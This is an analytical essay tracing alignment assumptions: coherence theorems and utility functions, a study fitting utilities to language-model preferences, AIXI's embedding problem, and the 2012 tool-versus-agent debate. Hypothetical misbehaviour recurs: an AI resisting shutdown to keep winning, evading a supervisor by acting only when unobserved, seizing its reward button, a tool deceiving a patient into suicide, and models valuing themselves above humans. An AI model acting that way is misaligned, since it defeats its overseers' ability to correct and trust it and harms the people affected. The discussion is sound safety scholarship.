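Omohundro did argue that a self-rewriting AI has a reason to state its goals clearly if it can foresee that its later versions will also rewrite themselves. Its first programmers may have left those goals implicit in some algorithm, and the AI might change them by accident when it rewrites itself. Its whole future would then go wrong by its present standards. Without a clear statement of its goals, he said, a mutation or a malicious suggestion might turn a book-loving agent into one that burns books. In the abstract of *Paper on the Basic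 AI Drives* (2007), his longer treatment, he likewise predicts that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and "represent them as economic utility functions".

This argument depends on self-modification, not on money pumps. It applies to a system that already has goals, understands its own workings, and is free to rewrite them. The system has goals by definition, because Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve some goal by taking the actions most likely to succeed. (Later lists of the field's assumptions include this one as goal-directedness.) He considered the starting architecture and said he didn't care whether people built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because all of them would face the same pressures. But his argument gives no reason to expect an explicit utility function in a trained system that never redesigns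 itself.

Yudkowsky was more careful about this step. His 2017 essay describes Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Robert's spending will look as though he puts a consistent price on a life, because otherwise he could save more people with the same money. But if he accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has none in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. He may never have thought of a number. Yudkowsky wrote that the argument proves nothing about a specific dollar value in Robert's head, and that utility isn't "a solid thing, a separate thing".

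This is strong evidence that by 2017 Yudkowsky saw the difference between describing an agent with a utility function and finding a utility function inside the agent. In the 2015 entry he had warned that coherence should not be a "load bearing premise" of a safe way to develop AI unless there were further safeguards. He thought the argument would probably not apply to some possible minds, and that something better than expected utility might exist. It is harder to know how many readers took in these qualifications, because the picture of a machine with a goal written inside it is much easier to remember.

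### Theorems that say less than their users needed

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviewed the theorems that alignment writers had cited and found that none establishes the link between avoiding losses and maximizing expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments, which show how to make a guaranteed profit from someone whose probabilities are inconsistent, do involve losses, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences.

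Yudkowsky had written that his examples were only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He believed the real argument was Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he admitted he could not reduce to a simple demonstration. According to Thornley, that theorem connects losses with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley objects mainly to completeness. He imagines someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. If she still can't choose, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function represents her preferences.

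A trader can try to exploit the gap in her preferences. She has no preference between the egg and the album, so she might swap the egg for the album. She also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she might then swap again and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that nothing forces her to make the second swap. She can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she would then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. He proves that if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades, this policy protects her from every money pump for completeness and never makes her act against a preference.

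Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, offers the most thorough defence of the axioms, but Thornley points out that the book assumes completeness in all its arguments for the other three axioms. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works when the aim is only to predict behaviour, but he finds a gap in the argument for continuity. An agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. This violates continuity and may be unwise, but the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss, because the penny always buys a lower chance of that outcome.

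These objections seriously weaken the claim of mathematical proof, but they weaken the expectation that advanced AI will be roughly coherent less. Bales notes that theorists can drop the continuity axiom, and even completeness, and still model the agent formally, though the model may predict less.

### The price of being unexploitable

Yudkowsky's argument from optimization pressure depends on exploitable preferences harming an agent enough for the pressure to remove them. Bales doubts that they usually do, and one of his examples is a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member has consistent preferences, but the board as a whole prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies make decisions by majority vote even though they face fierce competition.

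Agents with inconsistent preferences can avoid exploitation partly because a money pump needs an operator who knows about the circular preference, wants to exploit it, and has the right goods to trade. Anyone that determined could usually find an easier method, such as lying to the victim or knowing more about the stock market, and consistent preferences protect against neither. Consistency also takes computation that an AI could use for something more valuable, such as learning about the stock market. Bales concludes that full immunity probably isn't worth the resources it requires, and that the pressure to avoid exploitation will more plausibly push AI only part of the way towards expected-utility maximization.

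Greater intelligence may even make the axioms harder to satisfy. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying them than humans do, perhaps because an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. He also cites Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 "hot mess" theory, that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. The dispute was still going on in February 2026, when a LessWrong post that links to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argued that an Anthropic paper known as "Hot Mess" had overstated its case.

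### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah made an objection that applies even if advanced AI satisfies every axiom. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to him, summarizes it: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing one does not show that a system is pursuing a goal.

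The utility function is easy to construct. Let h* be the complete history of what an agent did and what happened to it. Define

U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and 0 for every other history.

Under this construction, whatever the agent did has the highest possible utility. The woman who paid $3 to end up with A again was maximizing a utility function that assigns 1 to making exactly those trades, and a robot whose motors run on random numbers is maximizing one that assigns 1 to exactly the movements it makes. The construction can also cover what an agent would have done in other circumstances, by assigning 1 to each action its rule of behaviour would select after a given history and 0 to the alternatives.

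Bales makes the same point with an example about trading food. An agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent may simply prefer a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, so the trades don't show that its preferences are circular.

To rule anything out, a theorist has to restrict what the utility function can depend on. Suppose the woman began with A and $100, and her utility depends only on what she has at the end, with more money always better. Then A and $97 is worse than A and $100, so no such utility function makes her trades optimal. The restriction is an assumption about what she cares about, and it doesn't follow from the axioms.

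Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. The coherence arguments may imply pressure against behaviour that they permit. An agent could, in principle, value going in circles for its own sake. But an agent that values almost anything that money or time can get it has a reason to stop, and training that scores results will tend to remove the habit.

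Both sides can be right. There are good reasons to expect some AI systems to care about outcomes, most plainly that people want outcomes and train for them. Those reasons come from facts about training and what people will pay for, and the theorem adds little to them. Bales suggests that once researchers know enough about an AI's likely goals to make the formula informative, that knowledge may matter more than the formula. For example, an AI whose utility function counts chess games won, anywhere and at any time, has a use for survival and unlimited resources. The danger comes from the goal's lack of limits, and a perfectly coherent agent could have a modest goal instead.

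### Behaviour whatever the architecture

Defenders of the maximizer model can answer complaints about its architecture by saying that it specifies no architecture and describes only what effective behaviour looks like from outside. On this view, researchers can predict that a very capable AI will get what it is aiming for without knowing how it works, just as a weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will beat her without knowing how the grandmaster thinks. Bales also adopts this "as if" reading, because whether a system really calculates expected utilities doesn't matter for predicting what it will do.

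This is a good defence of some of the model's uses. Omohundro's chess robot can't win any more games if someone switches it off, so if it reliably acts to win as many as possible, it has a reason to prevent that. The prediction depends on how persistently and widely the robot pursues wins, and a trained network could do this with no separate goal in it.

Other uses of the model require the machine to contain a utility function and a process that maximizes it. In the same talk, Omohundro warned that a chess robot whose utility function is to maximize an internal counter of games won would just increase the counter without playing chess. His solution was to write the utility function in terms of what people want to happen in the world. Both the problem and the solution assume that someone writes a utility function and that the machine then maximizes it. Someone who defends the model only as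 a description of behaviour has to give up this kind of engineering advice or argue for it separately.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether engineers should want a maximizer. They argue that maximizing expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency, and that developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are locally coherent but fit no overall utility function. In his 2015 entry, Yudkowsky had allowed that building a deliberately incoherent system might be possible, though difficult, because the system might modify itself or create other agents that lacked the incoherence.

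Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that work on language models still uses much of the older vocabulary. Training from human feedback is usually based on the assumption that a reward function can capture people's preferences, and researchers often describe the danger of a badly trained model as a mismatch between the utility function it learned and the one people intended.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

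If the maximizer model is about behaviour, researchers can test how well it describes a language model. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then had each model choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, 10 in each order, to correct for any tendency to favour the first option. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used only a sample, about 9,000 under their default formula.

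They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Their method gives each outcome x a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have means 1 apart and variances of 0.5 each, for example, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time. To check the fit, the researchers used comparisons that they had held back.

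The fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of the held-back comparisons for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and in 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. GPT-4o also favoured one outcome in a pair 90.3% of the time on average, against 58.7% for random answers. The random figure is above 50% because 20 coin flips seldom split evenly. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle like the one in the money pump. Across models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.756 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

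The researchers also tested gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The correlation between MMLU score and this gap was −0.874.

Shah's objection doesn't apply to this result, because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance and tested the utilities on answers not used in the fitting. The utilities could easily have failed to predict those answers, as they did for random answers. So the maximizer model captures something about how these language models choose, and it captures more in the more capable ones, roughly as Omohundro and Yudkowsky would have expected.

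The question format limits what the result shows about completeness, because a model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't report that it is unable to compare two outcomes. Thornley had already argued, about agents in general, that having to choose something is no evidence of complete preferences. GPT-4o's high confidence makes it unlikely that it was choosing at random for most pairs, but it might have been breaking ties consistently by some superficial feature of the wording. Researchers could investigate this with Thornley's test, improving one outcome slightly, as with the dollar added to the egg, and seeing whether close choices shift as they would for an indifferent agent.

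Random answers are also a weak baseline. A model that had learned from human writing how people usually rank money, mugs and scientific discoveries would give coherent answers too, whether or not it cared about any of them. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the preferences go beyond copying, and report some that few people would endorse, including cases in which a model valued itself above humans. But the models were choosing between written descriptions, and a questionnaire can't measure whether a model also acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, as a utility maximizer in Omohundro's sense does.

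Mazeika and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three of Meta's Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion adjustable connection strengths. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. The probes did little better than chance on the smallest model. On larger models their accuracy approached that of the utilities fitted directly to the answers. This is the closest the study comes to finding a utility function inside the machine, but a probe can detect a quantity that the network never uses to choose. To test this, researchers would have to change the internal activity that the probe measures and see whether the model's choices change.

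## The boundary between agent and world, an assumption that was found

Researchers noticed early that one of the five premises was a clean boundary between agent and world, and they started a research programme to do without it. They called the boundary Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. A real AI has no such boundary, because it runs on a computer that other objects can break.

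### Why AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head

Suppose someone could run AIXI on a chip in a robot's head, with an anvil within reach. To decide whether to drop the anvil on the robot's head, AIXI works out what each program that fits its experience would print next. These programs may describe the anvil, the robot and even the chip in detail, but none can reproduce what the chip is computing, because AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable programs. AIXItl has a similar gap, because it needs far more computing time than it allows any program it considers.

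The planning part of the equation also assumes that AIXI will pick the best available action at every later step until its lifetime ends. No hypothesis can alter this, because the hypotheses are programs and the maximization happens outside them. AIXI therefore can't predict that it will stop choosing actions, even when it predicts that the camera will go dark or that the arm will stop moving.

AIXI might still avoid the anvil if it expected the blow to end its rewards, but its preference for simple programs gives it little reason to expect that. Suppose it receives 0.5 per step and has 1,000 steps left. The simplest program that fits its experience predicts that the blow will change nothing. A second program adds a rule that rewards fall to 0 forever after the blow, and a third adds a rule that they rise to 1 forever. If each rule takes 20 extra bits, each of these programs has about a millionth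 of the first one's weight. The predicted loss of 500 and gain of 500 cancel out, so any small reason to try the experiment would be enough for AIXI to try it. These numbers are invented, and different experience could lead AIXI to avoid the anvil. A person would not give the two rules equal weight, because she knows that her brain does her thinking and that an anvil would crush it.

### From a blog comment to a formal problem

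Yudkowsky made the anvil argument in a comment on Overcoming Bias, before LessWrong grew out of that blog. He was answering people who said AIXItl would give us a working AI if we had enough computing power. He raised it again in 2012, alongside the reward channel, in his reply on "Tool AI".

Also in 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence", which tried to define intelligence for an agent that is part of its environment. They imagined a designer who chooses an agent and places it in the world, and measured the agent's intelligence from the designer's point of view. Demski and Garrabrant later objected that the theory still relies on a designer who is itself a superintelligence thinking about reality from outside.

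Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, gave the fullest statement of the case. In an earlier post he had described three consequences of the boundary: AIXI can't conceive of its own death, it cares only about its inputs, and it has no reason to improve its own hardware. Here he examined the obvious fixes, in a dialogue between himself and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI.

Xia first proposes a scanner that shows AIXI the state of its own transistors. Bensinger replies that AIXI would then predict the scanner's output very well but would still treat its future choices as independent of those transistors.

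She then suggests training AIXI by having a supervisor punish it a little whenever it approaches a cliff, until it stays away. Bensinger answers that this teaches AIXI to predict the supervisor. It would not avoid dangers that the supervisor failed to recognize. It might also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and wait until it is alone to explore the bottom of the cliff.

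Xia's most technical patch adds a third symbol, meaning death, to the 0s and 1s that programs can print. No program may print anything else after it. Bensinger replies that for any program that prints only 0s and 1s and then switches to the unseen symbol, there is a simpler program that continues as before. Xia points out that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 a good predictor expects 2 and then perhaps zeros forever, so an endless blank can be a simple prediction. Bensinger accepts the example but doubts that an agent's experience would follow such a regular countdown as it approached a cliff.

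### Can AIXI learn that it can break?

Bensinger thought a better design must be possible because humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. A commenter replied that his children would have done much the same long ago if their parents hadn't stopped them. Bensinger agreed that a realistic picture of oneself isn't enough without experience. He also said his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

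Another commenter described a case in which AIXI might learn to predict the effect of its own destruction. Suppose AIXI runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. Each time someone destroys a machine, AIXI can no longer observe or act there. After a few such losses, it could predict what losing the last machine would do to its rewards, since Solomonoff induction is best at extending patterns. This is a strong reply for an agent that can lose its parts one at a time, but it doesn't help an agent with a single chip.

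AIXI specialists were unconvinced for a different reason. AIXI can already represent seeing black forever with the worst possible reward, and one of three specialists who sent Bensinger anonymous comments saw no real difference between that and having no more observations. The specialist added that any learner, human or not, can make a fatal mistake before learning that it is fatal.

Hutter has also maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil. According to Cole Wyeth, Hutter argues that people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. Wyeth and Hutter eventually traced their disagreement to a gap in AIXI's definition, which doesn't specify what AIXI should do after a history that includes actions it would never have chosen. Engineers could produce such a history by putting electrodes in its chip.

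The natural extension has AIXI treat its past bad moves as if someone else had chosen them, so it learns nothing about its chip. Wyeth's variant ignores the record of its actions and uses its past observations to work out what it would have chosen at each step. If it would have raised its left arm, but the camera shows the right arm going up whenever engineers touch the chip, it can learn that mismatch as a regularity in the environment.

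Wyeth proved a precise version of this. Let f be the interference, which turns chosen actions into different ones, μ the environment, and μ_f the same environment with the interference built into it. Writing V for expected total reward,

V(variant with its actions altered by f, in μ) = V(ordinary AIXI, in μ_f)

If f is computable, μ_f is one more program that AIXI can consider, so the variant handles tampering as well as AIXI handles any other feature of its world. Wyeth then argues informally that an agent which has seen small, harmless tampering cause small disturbances will expect a falling anvil to cause a permanent one, perhaps ending all reward. It will therefore leave the anvil alone, even though it still can't represent its choices as depending on its chip.

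The argument assumes that engineers tamper with the chip safely before they give the agent strong arms. Wyeth doesn't claim to have solved every problem of embedding, and he could not prove whether his variant would seek more computing power for itself. He also notes that in the latest definition of AIXI, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than one. Theorists can read the missing probability as the chance that observations stop, so AIXI is no longer immortal by definition. It would still have to connect anvils with that ending.

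One reader objected that the comparison with humans is weaker than it seems, because people who can't feel pain do blind and maim themselves. This suggests that humans avoid anvils partly because of built-in punishments, which favours Xia's second patch. Nobody has shown that AIXI would destroy itself, but its definition doesn't rule that out, and the best repair so far requires both a changed definition and careful teachers.

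### Embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant wanted a theory that treats agents as part of the world from the start. They contrast Alexei, the video-game player who stands for AIXI, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Emmy has no screen or controller to mark where she ends. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold even one complete description of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can change herself and other things can change her. Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting difficulties into four overlapping areas.

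The first is decision theory, which has to explain what it means for Emmy to choose when her choice is just another fact about the world. The paper's example is an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and can read its own source code. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays better, and takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0."

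1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of P. Its code then makes it take the $5.
2. The first half of P is now true. The second half is true as well, because logic counts "if X, then Y" as true whenever X is false, and the agent didn't take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this by studying its own code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, states that any system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

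With enough time to search, the agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. The prediction that leads it to reject the $10 is correct only because it rejects the $10. Alexei can't make this mistake, since he never reasons about himself.

The problem of embedded world-models is how an agent can represent a world that is larger than the agent and contains it. As an analogy, if the builders of an unfinished road will see a map of it and build the road to prove the map wrong, no map can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows.

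Robust delegation is the problem of creating, or growing into, a more capable successor that still serves the original goals. A machine trying to help people might be like an adult trying to help a toddler, who can seem to want almost anything depending on how the adult asks.

Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. An agent that wants to save the world might set up a subordinate that only tries to make money. The subordinate could propose plans that look like ordinary business but would destroy the world for a larger profit.

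Demski and Garrabrant used the puzzle to show that researchers lacked a theory of something people do without effort, not to predict that future machines would leave $10 bills on the table. They also explained why assuming unlimited computing power was more than an openly stated simplification in this case. AIXI can examine every possible world only because it is bigger than any of them. An agent inside its world faces problems that are "different in kind", so it can't solve them with an approximation of AIXI's method that uses less computing power.

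### How researchers could see it

The boundary assumption may have been easy to notice because it leads AIXI to fail by its own standard, which is to maximize reward. An AIXI that drops an anvil on its own chip collects no reward afterward, so researchers using the model could catch the error without having seen any other kind of AI. When AIXI seizes its reward button, however, it succeeds by that standard, and anyone who objects has to appeal to what people wanted.

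They did have to picture AIXI running on a physical machine, since the equation contains nothing about anvils or chips. This came naturally to people who expected somebody to build a powerful AI. They also had humans as an example of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. Together these made the problem look simple, and one reader told Bensinger that AIXI's defects were so obvious that anyone who needed a long explanation was unlikely to contribute much.

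However, some of the people who knew the equation best saw no wrong result. Hutter had drawn the agent and environment as separate machines in 2003, so the premise was never hidden, and he still judges it harmless. Yudkowsky and Bensinger added an argument that it mattered, which moved the premise, in terms of the four states, from stated and judged harmless to stated and disputed.

The boundary also conflicted with the future that most worried MIRI's researchers. They expected an AI to redesign itself and become far more intelligent, but Bensinger argued that an agent would not do this if it couldn't see its hardware as the source of its thoughts. A model of superintelligence that couldn't improve itself obviously didn't fit what they expected, whether or not it would destroy its own hardware. Both explanations fit the record, and in both the assumption conflicted with something its users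 already believed.

### What the repair kept

Bensinger wanted to replace AIXI's hypotheses with descriptions of whole universes, along with "bridge hypotheses" that link physical events in a machine to what the machine observes. An agent could then consider which object in the universe it is, and what would happen to its observations if that object broke. He admitted that the proposal was informal and might prove worse than AIXI once someone worked out the mathematics. The AI he had in mind would still be "doing optimization over an external universe" and would still begin by preferring simple hypotheses.

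Emmy also keeps much of the old model of an agent. Demski and Garrabrant begin with the task of designing an AI to achieve a real-world goal. They treat optimization as clearly an important part of agency, though they concede that nobody can yet define it for an embedded agent. In discussing robust delegation, they assume there are goals to pass on.

"Embedded Agency" does loosen two other premises. It allows that an agent may be unable to write out what it wants, which makes the goal less like a separate part of the agent. Its discussion of subsystem alignment also covers optimizers that nobody designed, which can appear when a search over many possible programs happens to select one that pursues its own aims. Such a search is much closer to training a system than to specifying its design.

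But a reader who accepted the whole critique of the boundary would still picture an AI that has a goal and looks for the best way to achieve it. One participant in the LessWrong discussions feared that AIXI-style models were "shiny objects" distracting people who liked clean designs, while a project using quick-and-dirty search produced the first dangerous AI.

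## The 2012 dispute over tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that a powerful AI had to act at all. Critics of the Cartesian boundary mostly assumed that it did. In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute (SI) on LessWrong, and a reader reposted part of it as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He argued that SI had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent, and had simply assumed that a central utility function would drive any artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

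### Google Maps as a model

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, because it isn't built to maximize anything by getting the driver to follow its route. He acknowledged that one could fit a utility function to its behaviour, "as to any set of actions". Shah made much the same point against coherence arguments six years later.

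Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarizes the calculation for its user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent. Watson, IBM's quiz program, spoke its answers on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidate answers and their scores.

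SI's researchers had already discussed "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. Karnofsky thought they pictured it as an agent trapped in a box, or as an agent whose carefully designed utility function made it want to be helpful, whereas his tool would want nothing. He traced the assumption that an AI would be an agent to texts such as Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives, whose conclusions could not persuade anyone who doubted that an AI has goals by definition. Yudkowsky's post *Dreams of Friendliness* had argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to find good answers among a vast number of bad ones. Karnofsky found this argument vague, and it did not explain why existing software could find good answers while running as a tool.

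### The code for a tool

Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier in an argument with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported SI's work. Their call and the emails that followed survive in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. In one email Karnofsky wrote his tool as a short program. In words, it does the following:

1. Construct a utility function from the user's request.
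2. Go through all possible actions, one at a time.
3. Predict the outcome of each action from the data.
4. Score that outcome with the utility function.
5. If the score is the best so far, remember it and the action.
6. When no actions are left, report the best one.

Suppose a user wants to get to the airport quickly, and the three possible routes take 30, 35 and 50 minutes. Step 1 might define the utility of a route as minus its travel time. The loop then scores the routes −30, −35 and −50, and step 6 displays the 30-minute route. If a programmer changes "report" to "execute" in step 6 and leaves the other five steps the same, a self-driving car sets off along that route.

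Karnofsky wrote that constructing the utility function would take a human-quality understanding of what the speaker wants. The list of actions and the data would be fixed in advance, with more data than any person could process. The report would resemble the Google Maps display, with predictions for each part of the plan. Only the prediction in step 3 would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He expected engineers to achieve that by working out how humans predict and running the same method on better hardware.

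This program keeps most of the architecture that Karnofsky was criticizing. Its goal is a separate part, arguably easier to replace than AIXI's because each user supplies a new one. Its ability comes from searching over consequences. The boundary between the program and the world remains, since the program takes in fixed data and returns a report. The only premise it clearly loosens is that the system starts without human knowledge.

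Karnofsky also shared the premise that engineers would specify the design, and he argued for it. A program can learn superhuman chess by trial and error because programmers can simulate chess. Learning general intelligence that way, he wrote, would seem to require a perfect simulation of the entire real world. He concluded that people would probably have to understand and formalize intelligence first. Tallinn mentioned unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in unlabelled data, but only as something he took Karnofsky's scenario to exclude. Neither considered that a program might learn much of what it needed from human writing.

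One of Tallinn's two main worries about the design was that anybody could connect the tool to a trivial "master" program that kept asking for the best action and carrying it out. He imagined one that repeatedly asked which data to send over the internet to minimize atmospheric oxygen. Karnofsky accepted that such a program would probably be easy to add, and that the tool would be enormously dangerous in the hands of someone greedy or malicious. But he expected people to connect software to the world only once they were very confident it was safe.

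Tallinn also worried about the prediction function, which he called "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. He asked what the system would do with a really hard question, and what would stop it from causing harm, such as by taking over more computers, while it worked out the answer. Karnofsky replied that prediction is only calculation, and that people constantly consider actions without performing them.

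A commenter on the 2012 post noticed that the same function was ambiguous. It could predict what would happen if people carried out an action, or what would happen if the program printed it. In the first case, the program ranks plans by how well they would work. In the second, it ranks messages by their effects on the reader, so a false or frightening message could rank highest even though the program only reports. Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone therefore depends on which prediction the program makes, and his code doesn't specify which.

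### Yudkowsky's four points

Yudkowsky answered the following month in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He denied Karnofsky's claim that tools would make SI's research irrelevant, which Tallinn had left largely unchallenged. He argued that either kind of AI would need a predictive model of the world, and that somebody would have to make sure it could find the user within that model. He thought a team building a tool would need nearly the same talents as one building an agent, just as an expert in optimizing orange sales could also optimize banana sales. Karnofsky's program supports Yudkowsky's argument, since five of its six steps are the same for tools and agents. The argument is weaker for an AI that doesn't work through those steps.

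Second, he argued that tools have hidden dangers of their own. He called four parts of Karnofsky's design "magical", meaning that nobody had explained them: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, choosing a plan without checking every possibility, and explaining the plan.

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show why choosing a plan is hard. A computer can work out exactly what any sequence of moves will do, but he wrote that it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in at most 20. A general planner would have to settle for good plans rather than the best ones, and the plan it found would depend on its search method as well as its utility function.

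Explaining a plan can be just as hard. If someone asked the chess program Deep Blue why it had recommended a pawn move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of continuations. *Tools versus agents*, another reply to Karnofsky, illustrates the hope behind tool AI with a system asked to "prevent human suffering". It returns two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. The choice is easy because each plan comes with an honest description. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, pointed out, however, that a summary might leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or present it in the most attractive way.

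Users could require the tool to give plans that people understand, but then it would choose what to tell them partly for the effect on them. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example of how this can go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool predicts that he will take his own life if told that he will certainly die soon, so it tells him this to get rid of the disease at no cost.

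Yudkowsky's third point was that tool AI was not so obvious a solution that SI had been negligent in not discussing it. His fourth was that the world needed full-time specialists in AI safety, just as it needs specialists in pricing financial options or comparing charities. He argued that only such people could judge how much safety is gained when an AI's plans have to pass through a human. He said he had tried to state that gain precisely and had not got very far. This is a good argument for employing specialists, and Karnofsky's idea gave them a worthwhile question, but the argument is not evidence that the specialists at SI had the right picture of future AI.

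### Mathematics before safety

In his reply, Yudkowsky wanted designers to describe any proposed AI mathematically before they called it safe. In his view, an instruction to make suggestions without doing anything did not meet this standard, because it "is, in the end, just more English". He offered to point out the vague parts of any specification until it was clear enough for him to show a neutral judge how it would go wrong.

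The rule guards against a real mistake. "Describe the consequences of an action to the user" sounds harmless because a human listener fills in the purpose. Yudkowsky restated it as increasing the match between the user's beliefs and reality. A program could do this by informing the user, but also by making the world simpler or the user's beliefs easier to satisfy.

An instruction to list a plan's effects doesn't specify which effects matter. Yudkowsky imagined a plan that frees a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A tool could never finish reporting every effect of such a plan, so it has to pick out the ones people care about, such as the loss of the music. That requires a good deal of information about human values, and tool AI was supposed to avoid the problem of supplying it.

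In the comments, Karnofsky tried to meet the demand for mathematics. He proposed a program that would use AIXI's equation to compute the best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions about its effects. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the result looked safe, and only then carry out the policy by other means.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not do this even in principle. Its hypotheses may represent the world in ways no human would recognize, and its plans are only motor signals. Because its goal is defined only in terms of its inputs, nobody can simply give it a goal in the outside world. He said that specifying such a goal was an unsolved problem even in a toy universe such as Conway's Game of Life, which is a grid of cells. This was true even for a goal as simple as making gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. He admitted that he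 didn't know how to describe Karnofsky's tool formally either.

The exchange can be read as showing either that the idea of a tool was confused or that the available formalism was too narrow to express it. Yudkowsky said he was not claiming that everything works like AIXI, only that people should look harder at an equation before deciding it does what they want. But both men had started with the whole agent. Karnofsky suggested keeping AIXI's planner and printing its output, rather than keeping only Solomonoff induction, AIXI's predictive half. Solomonoff induction's hypotheses would have been just as unreadable, but it would have given the two men a precise example of a tool to argue about.

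Yudkowsky's rule also excludes systems that nobody can yet specify. He knew such systems existed, because in the same discussion he invited Karnofsky to train a neural network and then ask why it had classified something as it did. Engineers can write down exactly how they train a network without knowing what the trained network will do, so mathematics that describes the training may not be enough to judge the result. The rule implies that people should not trust such a system, which is defensible as guidance on what to build. As a way of choosing which systems to study, however, it favours those that someone can already write down, and an expected-utility maximizer is among the easiest.

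Karnofsky set opaque systems aside for a different reason. He granted that some routes to AGI might not allow a tool mode, and gave the example of copying and enhancing a human mind as a "black box". But he argued that SI's theory would not apply to most such routes either. If programmers understood an AI well enough to install a utility function, they should be able to make it report instead of act. This was a strong reply to SI, but he did not pursue the possibility that AGI might come from a system whose programmers could do neither.

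As an alternative to proving safety in advance, Karnofsky proposed the usual approach to software development, which is to build something, examine it through a good interface, and improve it. He argued that Google Maps doesn't think like a person, but its map helps people understand its suggestions. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps was far simpler than a brain. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it had recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that the winners had good ways of finding out. Neither produced evidence.

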